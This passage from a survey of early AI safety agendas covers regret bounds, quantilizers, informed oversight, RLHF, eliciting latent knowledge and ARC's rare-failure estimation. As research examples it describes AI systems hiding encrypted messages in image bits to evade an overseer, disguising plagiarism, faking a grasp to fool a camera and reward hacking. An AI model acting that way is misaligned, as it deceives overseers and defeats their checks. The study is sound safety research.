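*T* to the power (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), times (ln *T*) to the power *n* + 1,

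plus the expected number of inputs outside the trusted region. The logarithms matter more than they seem to. With one dimension and a million rounds, the first part is about 1.9 million, leaving out constants, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. At a trillion rounds, it is about 8 per cent of the rounds.

The agent also accepts more risk when it expects to run for longer. In the trusted region, a single mistake can cause a loss of roughly *L* × ln *T*, which is 14 for a million rounds and 28 for a trillion if *L* is 1. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. The model therefore suits losses like a factory's broken machines, which later profits can pay for, but not deaths.

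### What the theorems assume

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. As before, *h* is roughly the number of steps that matter and *n* is the number of dimensions.

| Result | Where the learner gets information about danger | What it must have from the start | Must similar inputs be similarly safe? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning 2* | Harmless trials | A riskless arm and a good guess at where the dangers are | No | Number of trials does not depend on τ |
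| Taylor and Carey's adversarial model | Harmless trials | A riskless arm and fairly tight overestimates of risk | No | Regret and trials grow as *T*^(5/6) |
| Kosoy | An advisor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list with the true environment and advisor on it | No | Regret grows as *h*^(3/4), delegations as *h*^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | A mentor | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy | Yes | Added risk falls as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) |
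| Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | A mentor | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy | Yes | Regret and questions grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) |
| Liaw and Plaut | Its own mistakes | A policy that works on familiar inputs and a safe way to abstain | Yes | Regret grows as *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)), plus losses from distant inputs |

Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap, and the agent can then outperform the advisor. Plaut and colleagues don't require this of the mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so the agent may cause a catastrophe if the mentor eventually would. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where no reliably safe mentor exists.

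The assumption about policies is easier to satisfy than Kosoy's assumption about the world. A doctor's decisions may follow fairly simple rules even if nobody could write down a correct model of the patient's body. But these theorems assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, which real doctors don't do. Christiano and Kosoy's discussion of imitation had already shown how many more questions a learner may need when human answers vary.

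The regret bound in Kosoy's theorem grows with the number of hypotheses. The theorem requires a finite number of states, but the bound does not contain the linear factor in the number of states that Plaut and colleagues attribute to it. Kosoy has said that the agent can generalise to states it has never seen because each hypothesis covers all states. However, the agent must update its beliefs about every hypothesis, which is impractical when there are many.

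Local generalization replaces that list, but it is doubtful for some of the systems people now worry about. A coding agent's commands to delete two different folders may differ by a single character, and only one of the folders may have a backup. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good encoding of the situation places these two cases far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to know the encoding, only a way to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest one it has asked about. That requirement is still demanding, because if the measure puts the two folders close together, the agent could delete the one that has no backup without asking first.

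### Tests of these algorithms

Nobody appears to have tested any of these algorithms on a large model. Liaw and Plaut ran some numerical simulations, and the case for the other methods rests on proofs.

The algorithms would often be impossible to run as written. The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe requires the agent to keep a weight for each policy in a list of up to (41/ε)ᵈ, where *d* is the VC dimension. For *d* = 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, that limit is about 10⁵⁶. Plaut and colleagues describe the running time as an open problem.

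The test for unfamiliar inputs would be easier to try. Plaut and colleagues note that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances, and many detectors exist for neural networks. An experimenter could let a language model act only when the detector finds a similar earlier case in which a person chose the same action. The theorem would cover this system only if the detector's scores tracked differences in risk, and existing detectors can miss even plainly unfamiliar images.

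The closest experiments use a trained classifier to block dangerous behaviour. *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, does this for Atari games. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a similar filter for a text generator. The system keeps drawing outputs until the classifier accepts one, and the generator needs no further training. The classifier takes the place of Christiano's oracle and is still available when the system is in use, but it can make mistakes, and there is no mentor to consult about an unfamiliar text.

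## Which of the problems came with a bound and which with an experiment

Taylor and Carey could prove bounds on catastrophes because Christiano had said what a catastrophe was and who could recognise one. Most problems in the three agendas were stated less exactly. The table sorts MIRI's eight topics, the Google Brain paper's five problems and four of Christiano's proposals into three classes.

- Bound: somebody had proved a limit on failures or costs, or had at least asked for a specific one.
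- Guarantee wanted: the authors hoped for some general assurance but had not worked out what it should say.
- Experiment: the authors proposed something to build and test.

Each problem appears under the most exact form in which its authors posed it.

| Class | Problem | What counts as success | Main assumption | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Inductive ambiguity (MIRI) | No significant mistakes and a limited number of questions | One hypothesis is correct | Extend KWIK learning to richer classes and weaken the assumption |
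| Bound | Mild optimization (MIRI) | Good results at a limited hidden cost | A known range of actions is safe to sample from | Handle tasks where that range is hard to specify |
| Bound | Many answers a day, one human label (Christiano) | Few bad days, however many questions there are | The predictor is within 10 bits of a good-enough one | Find a strategy that needs no list of hypotheses |
| Bound | Learning with catastrophes (Christiano) | No catastrophe once the system is in use | An oracle recognises catastrophes during training | Improve Taylor and Carey's bounds |
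| Guarantee wanted | Robust human imitation (MIRI) | Reliably good answers of the kind a particular person gives | Many earlier answers by that person are available | Find the limits of two training methods |
| Guarantee wanted | Mimicry game (Christiano) | The machine learns any task that both players can do in a common way | The evaluator can tell success from failure | Bound how long the game takes |
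| Guarantee wanted | Act-based agents (Christiano) | The user's answers correct the agent's mistakes | The agent's first model of the user is roughly right | Say which preferences are narrow enough |
| Guarantee wanted | Informed oversight (MIRI) | The overseer can judge every action accurately | The overseer is more capable than the system | Find out what the system should report |
| Guarantee wanted | Environmental goals (MIRI) | No credit for fooling the sensors | The system's world model separates real success from fake | Formalise a measure of likeness to a known success |
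| Guarantee wanted | Impact measures (MIRI) | A penalty for needless side effects only | Intended effects follow from achieving the goal | Separate effects by their causes |
| Guarantee wanted | Instrumental incentives (MIRI) | No reason to cause or resist a change of goal | Designers can combine two goals neutrally | Find a combination that meets three requirements |
| Experiment | Conservative concepts (MIRI) | Ordinary screwdrivers and no freak ones | The examples share features that a program can find | Combine existing methods and look for failures |
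| Experiment | Side effects (Google Brain) | The agent spares obstacles that nobody mentioned | Side effects are similar across tasks | Change the obstacle course every episode |
| Experiment | Reward hacking (Google Brain) | The agent achieves the real goal when it could fake it | Different hacks have common causes | Build worlds where agents can distort their own perceptions |
| Experiment | Scalable oversight (Google Brain) | Learning is nearly as fast as with full feedback | Cheap signals predict the real reward | Hide the reward in 90 per cent of episodes |
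| Experiment | Safe exploration (Google Brain) | One design avoids catastrophe in every test world | Dangers follow a pattern | Build a varied suite of test worlds |
| Experiment | Distributional shift (Google Brain) | Confidence matches accuracy on unfamiliar speech | Something stays the same between training and use | Test a recogniser on noisy and accented speech |

The Google Brain paper came with five experiments, but MIRI's agenda did not have a bound for each of its eight topics. Taylor and colleagues had theorems to build on for only two. For five others, they described the behaviour they wanted and some ideas for getting it. For the eighth, conservative concepts, they proposed trying existing methods and probing their limits.

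"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" also proposed an experiment for mild optimization, using games similar to old Atari games but with glitches that a clever player could exploit. A good method would score highly without using the glitches. This experiment would have fitted easily into the Google Brain paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted assurances as well as experiments. They hoped that methods against side effects would "prevent or at least bound" incidental harm, and they asked for statistical assurances about failures under distributional shift. Christiano's essays led to some problems that came with bounds and others that came with experiments.

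### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

A mild optimizer stops once it has done well enough. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, had suggested satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues saw a flaw, which Bostrom had acknowledged. Suppose a system needs a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of producing at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the requirement.

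Jessica Taylor's alternative, from 2015, is the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution *D* over actions, where *D*(*a*) might be the probability that a human would take action *a*. A quantilizer with setting *q* ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability in *D*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to *D*.

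1. It ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well it expects each to achieve the stated goal.
2. It keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*. If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has kept.

The kept probabilities sum to *q*, so dividing them by *q* makes them sum to 1. The quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) of taking any action therefore satisfies

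*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let each action have a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which the stated goal leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *D*(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of sampling from *D*. Picking from the top 10 per cent therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and picking from the top 1 per cent by at most 100.

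MIRI gave the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it crashes the market. Suppose one in a million of the trading plans a human might adopt would cause a crash, and these plans also make the most money. A maximizer would always pick one of them, while a quantilizer set to 1 per cent would pick one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guarantee if the designers know only that the base distribution's expected cost is below some limit. Suppose a strategy makes one action 200 times as probable as *D* does. If all the hidden cost lies on that action, the strategy's expected cost is 200 times the base distribution's. To guarantee a factor of 100, a strategy must keep every action's probability within 100 times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under that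 constraint by assigning the maximum allowed probability to the best actions first.

*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, describes a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw *N* actions from the base distribution and take the best one. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it is at most *N* times its base probability, so the expected cost is at most *N* times that of the base distribution.

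The discussion also compares how quantilizers and the KL penalty on language models handle rare disasters. A 1 per cent quantilizer has a KL divergence from its base distribution of at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. It can make an event at most a hundred times more likely, so one with a base probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ remains negligible. A policy that only has to keep its KL divergence below 6.6 bits can give the same event a probability of about 2 per cent, because KL divergence is an average and a single outcome can account for nearly all of it.

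### Why the base distribution is the difficulty

The usefulness of the quantilizer bound depends on the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues wanted one from which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1 per cent will probably solve the task. These requirements conflict for hard tasks. If only one in a million plans that a human might come up with would cure a disease, *q* must be about one in a million for the quantilizer to be likely to choose a cure. The bound then allows a million times the base distribution's expected cost. If one plan in a million is also catastrophic, the bound does not rule out a quantilizer that always chooses a catastrophic plan.

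A narrower base distribution, such as plans by leading medical researchers, would contain more cures. But somebody has to build it, usually by training a model of those researchers, and errors in that model affect the distribution. This problem therefore includes the problem of imitating a human safely. The base distribution must also give little weight to plans that hand the job to a maximizer, since a quantilizer might otherwise choose one.

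The bound weakens when decisions are repeated. A quantilizer that makes ten decisions in a row at 1 per cent each can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as probable as under the base distribution, so the bound is useless against harm that depends on the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a standard model of repeated decisions with a finite number of states. It treats the unknown cost as a penalty within the reward and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

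*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examined what happens when the stated goal omits benefits as well as costs. A weaker form of Taylor's guarantee still holds if the omitted benefits have an upper limit. Without a limit, large benefits from some actions can offset large costs from others in the base distribution's average, so the average no longer reveals those costs. Plain imitation or plain optimisation then has a better guarantee than quantilization.

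Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a reward that an agent can exploit. A car that should reach a finish line earns reward for being far to the right, and a hopping robot earns it for leaning forward. A pinball player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In each task, the quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of a set of human demonstrations.

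An ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The quantilizers did better than that learner, but seldom better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The quantilizer set to 1 per cent clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the car task and in pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

The theorem and the result are compatible because the theorem concerns exact sampling from a known distribution, whereas Carey's quantilizers had to learn from samples. The top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball games is only about four games.

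### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is the problem of training a system so that its overseer can tell how well it has done. It matters for approval-directed agents, which depend on the user's ability to judge their actions. Taylor and colleagues gave two examples in which the problem remains even though the overseer is more intelligent than the system.

In one example, a system writes stories and a human scores them. The system copies a published novel and rewords it enough to defeat a text search. A reader with both books side by side would notice the copying, but may first have to search a whole library for the original.

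In the other example, a system draws pictures of cats, and an overseer has to make sure that it is not sending secret messages. The system can hide an encrypted message in the least significant bits of the image, which also look random in a picture with no message. Without the key, even an overseer far more intelligent than the system has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

Christiano proposed training the system to produce a report along with each action. The report on a story might list the works the story borrows from. Training would reward an informative report even when the information lowers the story's score.

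Such a list would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a report on hidden messages would miss an offence that nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues did not know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to cover every offence. They reviewed methods for making neural networks more transparent and found that none dealt with a system capable of manipulating its supervisors. They admitted that much work remained to understand "what sort of formal or statistical guarantees we would want".

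*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries to supply such a guarantee. It describes a scoring rule that penalises apparent plagiarism, and bounds the expected value of cheating in a toy model that Christiano had proposed. The general version of the rule forbids any action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appears.

A rule of this kind may be hard to use in training. If a check finds the copied book once in a million tries, the penalty has to be about a million times the reward for a successful copy before plagiarism gains nothing on average. A system that learns by trial and error might write hundreds of thousands of stories without receiving that penalty.

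### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight in the Google Brain paper concerns scarce feedback. Taylor and colleagues distinguished it from informed oversight, where feedback need not be hard to obtain but the system is complex and may be deceptive. In the pole-balancing experiment, every reward the learner receives is correct, and the only difficulty is that there are so few.

Suppose the baseline algorithm needs 300 rewarded episodes to learn to balance the pole. It has to run about 3,000 episodes to get them, and the challenge is to use the 2,700 unrewarded ones that it discards. A learner could train a model to predict the reward from what happened in an episode, or use the unrewarded episodes to learn how the pole and cart move.

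Amodei and colleagues thought success was quite likely here because the reward is so simple. They proposed Atari games as the next step. The screen shows the score, so an agent that learns to read it needs very few direct rewards. In a harder version, the agent chooses when to see the reward, and might request the number of points it got when an enemy ship blew up.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests ways to make its game-playing test more like real supervision. The agent might be able to change the displayed score without changing the real one, or might have to pause the game to see its score. It might also have to learn a chain of increasingly rough substitutes for the score, such as sounds that usually accompany points. A cleaning robot would need a similar chain. Its real reward is a detailed human evaluation, which it can predict fairly well by asking "is the room clean?", or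 with even less effort by looking for dirt.

Amodei and colleagues hoped that having the robot predict a detailed evaluation from the user's reactions would also encourage honesty. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user looks pleased but the evaluation is bad. This makes the user's reactions less useful for predicting the evaluation, so the robot has an incentive not to hide messes. This works only if the detailed evaluation includes a look under the rug. Otherwise, the experiment becomes a problem of informed oversight.

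### The remaining problems

Side effects and impact measures are two names for roughly the same problem. Amodei and colleagues noted that the obvious solution, penalising an agent for changing the world, would also make it resist changes made by other people. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is not harmless for a robot carrying a heavy box. Limiting the agent's control over its surroundings, measured in bits, also fails, because a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as a single bit.

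Taylor and colleagues added that the penalty on impact must not apply to intended effects. A system told to build a house with little impact could improve its score by keeping the owner out. They considered exempting everything the finished house causes, but that would also exempt its later collapse if the design is unsound. The Google Brain experiment does not need a perfect definition of impact. An agent moves a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently in each episode, and the experimenter checks whether it learns to avoid breaking them.

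Taylor and colleagues thought that all reward hacking could be seen as a failure to give the system a goal about the world itself. As an example, they suggested scoring a situation by how closely it resembles one that certainly contains a sandwich, using whatever features best predict future observations. A photograph of a sandwich would then score badly, because moving the camera would expose it. But a "delusion box", a virtual reality that the system builds for itself, would score well, because it could supply the right observations forever. To address this, they suggested requiring the features to change slowly, so that the box's score would be lowered by the moment before the system enters it, when the system could still find out that there is no sandwich. Amodei and colleagues proposed simulations in which delusion boxes arise naturally, for instance because an agent can bend the light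 around itself.

A conservative concept must not be too simple or too strict. The simplest rule that fits 10,000 screwdrivers may also include tiny ones, while the strictest includes only those 10,000. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot that finds little in the fridge must decide whether the cat is food. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks, while a conservative one assumes the cat isn't food. Taylor and colleagues suggested counting only unambiguous cases as positive, so a KWIK learner would accept an object only if every remaining hypothesis classifies it as positive.

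For instrumental incentives, Taylor and colleagues came close to a specification. Designers should be able to switch a system from one goal to another. The system should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, have an incentive to preserve its ability to switch, and have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. The researchers knew of no design that met all three requirements. Rewarding a system for shutting down on request, for example, gives it a reason to make people want to shut it down.

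### How the authors described the difference

Taylor and colleagues called the Google Brain paper "more concrete" than their own. They said they had concentrated on broader, less explored topics and spent less time on areas where researchers could extend existing work. Amodei and colleagues said MIRI's earlier research had treated some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level", while they focused on "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems".

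MIRI placed its new agenda between two others. Its 2014 agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, because those would probably need the most work. The Google Brain paper started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect to other research. The new agenda was closer to machine learning than the 2014 agenda and less tied to current systems than the Google Brain paper.

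In her 2016 talk, which MIRI published, Taylor said that the Google Brain paper had "a more empirical focus", and cited safe exploration as a problem that is easy to study now and likely to matter later. She welcomed the variety, since researchers can be more confident in a conclusion when relatively independent approaches both reach it. The approaches were less independent than this suggests, because both agendas owed much to Christiano.

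In a conversation published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei called his disagreement with people who worked on long-term risk "more tactical". He was glad that somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted problems that researchers could study empirically straight away. He also said he had come to the subject partly hoping to find "some theoretical basis for guaranteeing that something bad won't happen".

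### The best case for each

Bounds are most useful where tests on present systems are misleading. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a more capable game-player may be less likely to win in the way its designers want, because it is better at finding glitches. A weak system can therefore pass a test because it hasn't found the glitches. The quantilizer bound avoids this problem because its derivation doesn't depend on how well the system ranks its actions, so it holds equally for a poor planner and a perfect one.

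A bound can also show researchers where to work next. Taylor's theorem formalized the intuition "don't try too hard" and made it clear that the hard part of building a safe quantilizer is finding a suitable base distribution.

The argument for experiments starts with problems that nobody could yet state exactly. A researcher would have to formulate a theorem about informed oversight before trying to prove it, but could set up the pole-balancing task at once. According to Conn's transcript, Amodei thought this explained why the Google Brain paper was received warmly. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a critic of long-term worries about AI, praised it, and Amodei believed that such critics had mainly objected to vagueness about how to work on the risks.

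Amodei also argued that researchers learn from an "empirical feedback loop", in which they suspect a problem, test for it, find that the system has one part of the problem and not another, and try again. Carey's quantilizers are a good example of testing that revealed something the proof could not. In theory, they were best suited to pinball, but they did best in the hopping task, where they had no guarantee.

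## What became of each agenda after 2016

MIRI's machine-learning agenda lasted about a year as a separate project. The problems described in the Google Brain paper became part of ordinary work at AI companies, where several of its authors held leading positions. Christiano helped start that experimental work and also kept looking for guarantees.

### The end of MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI announced the agenda in July 2016 and expected to spend about half its time on it. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left. Four other full-time researchers had joined, and MIRI's priorities had shifted. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", one of four parts of its older research programme on idealised agents.

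MIRI explained the change in November 2018. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers who had worked on the agenda had left on good terms for other projects, and their departure accounted for the largest gap between MIRI's planned and actual spending that year.

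In a more detailed account, Taylor said she had officially led the project but mostly did other work, including on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI therefore probably never spent half its time on the agenda.

She thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of the problems. She had included them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition that anyone could make progress on them. They were also poorly suited to pure theory, because it was often unclear what would count as a solution. She was not sure that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement.

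This fits most of MIRI's eight topics but not inductive ambiguity, which already had theorems to build on. Taylor had concrete ideas only about inductive ambiguity, and in retrospect she thought her approach looked like a dead end, though she was not very confident.

Other theorists have since found better bounds for learners that can abstain. Their work builds on KWIK learning and online learning theory, which both predate MIRI's agenda, so its resemblance to that agenda isn't evidence that MIRI influenced them. Kosoy's theorems do have a documented link to MIRI. MIRI's review lists her early work on delegation among the notable 2017 results in robust delegation, and MIRI later helped fund her work with Appel.

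MIRI did turn to experiments, but of a different kind from the Google Brain paper's. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, described a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent. MIRI's programmers wrote software to test their intuitions about such foundations, and MIRI kept the details private. It did not want to work on making existing systems more robust, because it expected that even great improvements would leave them too opaque to align.

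In December 2020, Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". MIRI still does some research, but in its 2024 strategy update it prioritized policy and communications. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and four co-authors, three of them from DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It tested training a system on a person's judgment of its behaviour instead of a reward written by a programmer. This idea is close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

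1. The agent acts in a game or a simulation, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to assign rewards that account for these choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.

All four steps continue throughout training, so the person keeps judging the agent's latest behaviour.

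To learn from the choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards with probabilities. If *R*(*A*) is the total reward it predicts for clip *A*, the probability that the person prefers *A* to *B* is

e^*R*(*A*) / (e^*R*(*A*) + e^*R*(*B*)).

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the person should prefer the first clip about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the log loss on the person's actual choices.

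On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as an ordinary learner that received the true reward. In seven Atari games, agents trained on about 5,500 comparisons learned to play, but matched the ordinary learner in only some of the games. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. This made the task harder in one respect than the challenge Amodei and colleagues had proposed, which hid the reward in 90 per cent of episodes, although a comparison also gives different information from a reward.

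The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

The agent was not act-based in Christiano's strict sense. A person judged short clips, but the agent maximised predicted reward over longer periods, so it could gain by accepting less reward at one moment to get more later. Carey's objection to approval-directed agents also applies, because a learner that searches for the highest predicted reward will tend to find the reward model's mistakes.

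The program trained several reward models and queried the person about the clips on which the models disagreed most, much as a KWIK learner queries when its hypotheses differ. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

The other experiment used only comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, the agent learned not to lose points but not how to win them, and it played endless repetitive rallies. A reward model that had fitted the early data well became unreliable once the agent behaved differently. Christiano had given the same reason for preferring online guarantees to batch guarantees. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons, though the paper proved no regret bound for this method.

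Continued feedback does not help when the behaviour deceives the person giving it. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added lines to the image to make depth easier to judge. This fixed the specific illusion but did not solve the general problem of informed oversight.

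### From games to language models

Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied the method to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make a model continue stories in a more positive or more descriptive style. When the researchers trained it to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences, which was an easy way to avoid factual errors and please people who had little time to check.

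At one point, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model still applied, so the system kept writing fluent English while it learned to produce the kind of text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a set of models meant to follow instructions. Christiano, Leike and Schulman co-wrote the paper. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Shared authors and a shared algorithm therefore connect the 2016 essays and the Google Brain paper with the most widely used AI systems.

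Terms from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reappeared in its authors' later work. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021 and co-wrote its 2022 study of scalable oversight. Participants answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a new list that kept robustness as a main heading and added the monitoring of deployed systems.

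### DeepMind's standard of sufficient trust

Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, who had worked on the 2017 experiment, turned reward models into a research agenda at DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) acknowledged the Google Brain paper, MIRI's machine-learning agenda and Christiano's work among the sources of the problems it discussed. It separated what an agent should achieve, which the reward model learns from the user, from how to achieve it, which the agent learns by reinforcement.

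There is a short argument that a suitable reward always exists if aligned behaviour is possible. The agent could be rewarded only while its history is one in which it avoids every problem, and an agent that maximises this reward will behave well. The argument does not show how to find the reward, so the agenda depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a system can learn what users want accurately enough. Most people learn each other's intentions, and neural networks had already learned vague concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This doesn't hold for a yes-or-no question, because someone who can't work out the answer can't tell whether "yes" is right. Leike and colleagues suggested also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

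They proposed training agents to help people judge tasks that they cannot judge unaided. A user evaluating a long report could have one agent check its sources and another check its calculations. Those agents would also learn from reward models, but on easier tasks. The scheme resembles Christiano's tree of questions, and errors could spread upwards through it in the same way.

Leike and colleagues held that complete trust in a system is impossible and unnecessary. They thought it was enough to say with confidence that new systems are "more aligned than the current systems", and did not require zero significant mistakes. They listed theoretical guarantees and formal verification as ways to increase trust, alongside testing, interpretability and design choices.

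This standard lets researchers count a partial improvement as success, which MIRI's did not. It is weaker than it may seem, because a company can give a better system more work. A new agent that makes half as many harmful mistakes per task but does ten times as many tasks will make five times as many harmful mistakes in total. The comparison also does not measure how serious each mistake could be, and more capable agents can do more damage.

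### Christiano's later work on worst cases

While preference learning spread, Christiano continued to work on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training. In *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018), he discussed three approaches: searching for inputs that make a model fail, examining the model's internal workings, and proving properties of the model. The exchange on regret bounds that year concerned the first approach.

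Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, tested that approach on the filtered text generator that Ziegler described on AXRP. The filter was supposed to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. After the researchers trained it on failures that contractors had found, contractors using a special tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. The training made the filter harder to fool but did not guarantee that it would never fail.

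In 2021, Christiano distinguished this problem from what he called low-stakes alignment. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much and people can collect new data and retrain the system before many bad decisions add up. An online guarantee is then nearly enough, as long as people can judge the system's decisions correctly. He put catastrophes aside for a time and worked on meeting that condition at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded that year.

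*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent what happened to the diamond, even though the video doesn't show it. The problem is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to tell people what happened.

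The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people understand and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they don't. At least two reporters would do well in training.

- The direct translator finds out where the diamond is according to the predictor, and puts this into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Christiano had described the same ambiguity in 2016 for questions whose answers nobody knows, and MIRI's topic of environmental goals is closely related. Labelling errors favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If people mislabel ten of 10,000 training videos, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,990.

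Christiano and colleagues judged proposals by having a "builder" suggest a training strategy and a "breaker" describe a possible case in which it would fail, rather than by proof or experiment. The case does not have to be likely. For instance, the breaker can suppose that the predictor reasons with a network of simple probabilistic dependencies and that the human reasons with a different one. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to change the strategy.

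Researchers can use the game to reject a bad idea in an afternoon, long before anyone could test it on a powerful system. However, a strategy that survives may still fail on a counterexample nobody thought of. In December 2021, the three authors were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. ARC then invited proposals, received 197, and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but nobody had a complete solution.

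### Heuristic arguments and rare failures

ARC next looked for a method between proof and testing. A proof about a large neural network may be impossibly long, while testing provides little evidence about rare inputs. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which produce a best estimate that may be wrong. Their basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

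Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if two of its internal units are active together, and each is active on one input in 100,000. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion per input, so random testing would need about ten billion inputs to find one. If we then learn that both units respond to the same feature of the input, the estimate goes up, perhaps to nearly one in 100,000. ARC wanted a general procedure for making and revising such estimates, but had not found one.

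In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at ARC tested simpler methods for estimating how likely a small language model was to produce a particular rare word. One method searched for inputs that led to the word, then corrected for the bias this introduced with the same importance weighting as Taylor's learner for catastrophes. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both were more accurate than random sampling, and the search method was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton argued that training a model to reduce such an estimate of its failure rate would generalise adversarial training, because the model would improve even when nobody had found an actual failure.

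In 2025, ARC adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. This gave its theorists a baseline to beat, as Amodei and colleagues had wanted for their experiments. Christiano had left ARC by then to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023, ARC's team for testing dangerous abilities became the nonprofit METR, which works entirely by measurement.

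### Debate and the safety case built on it

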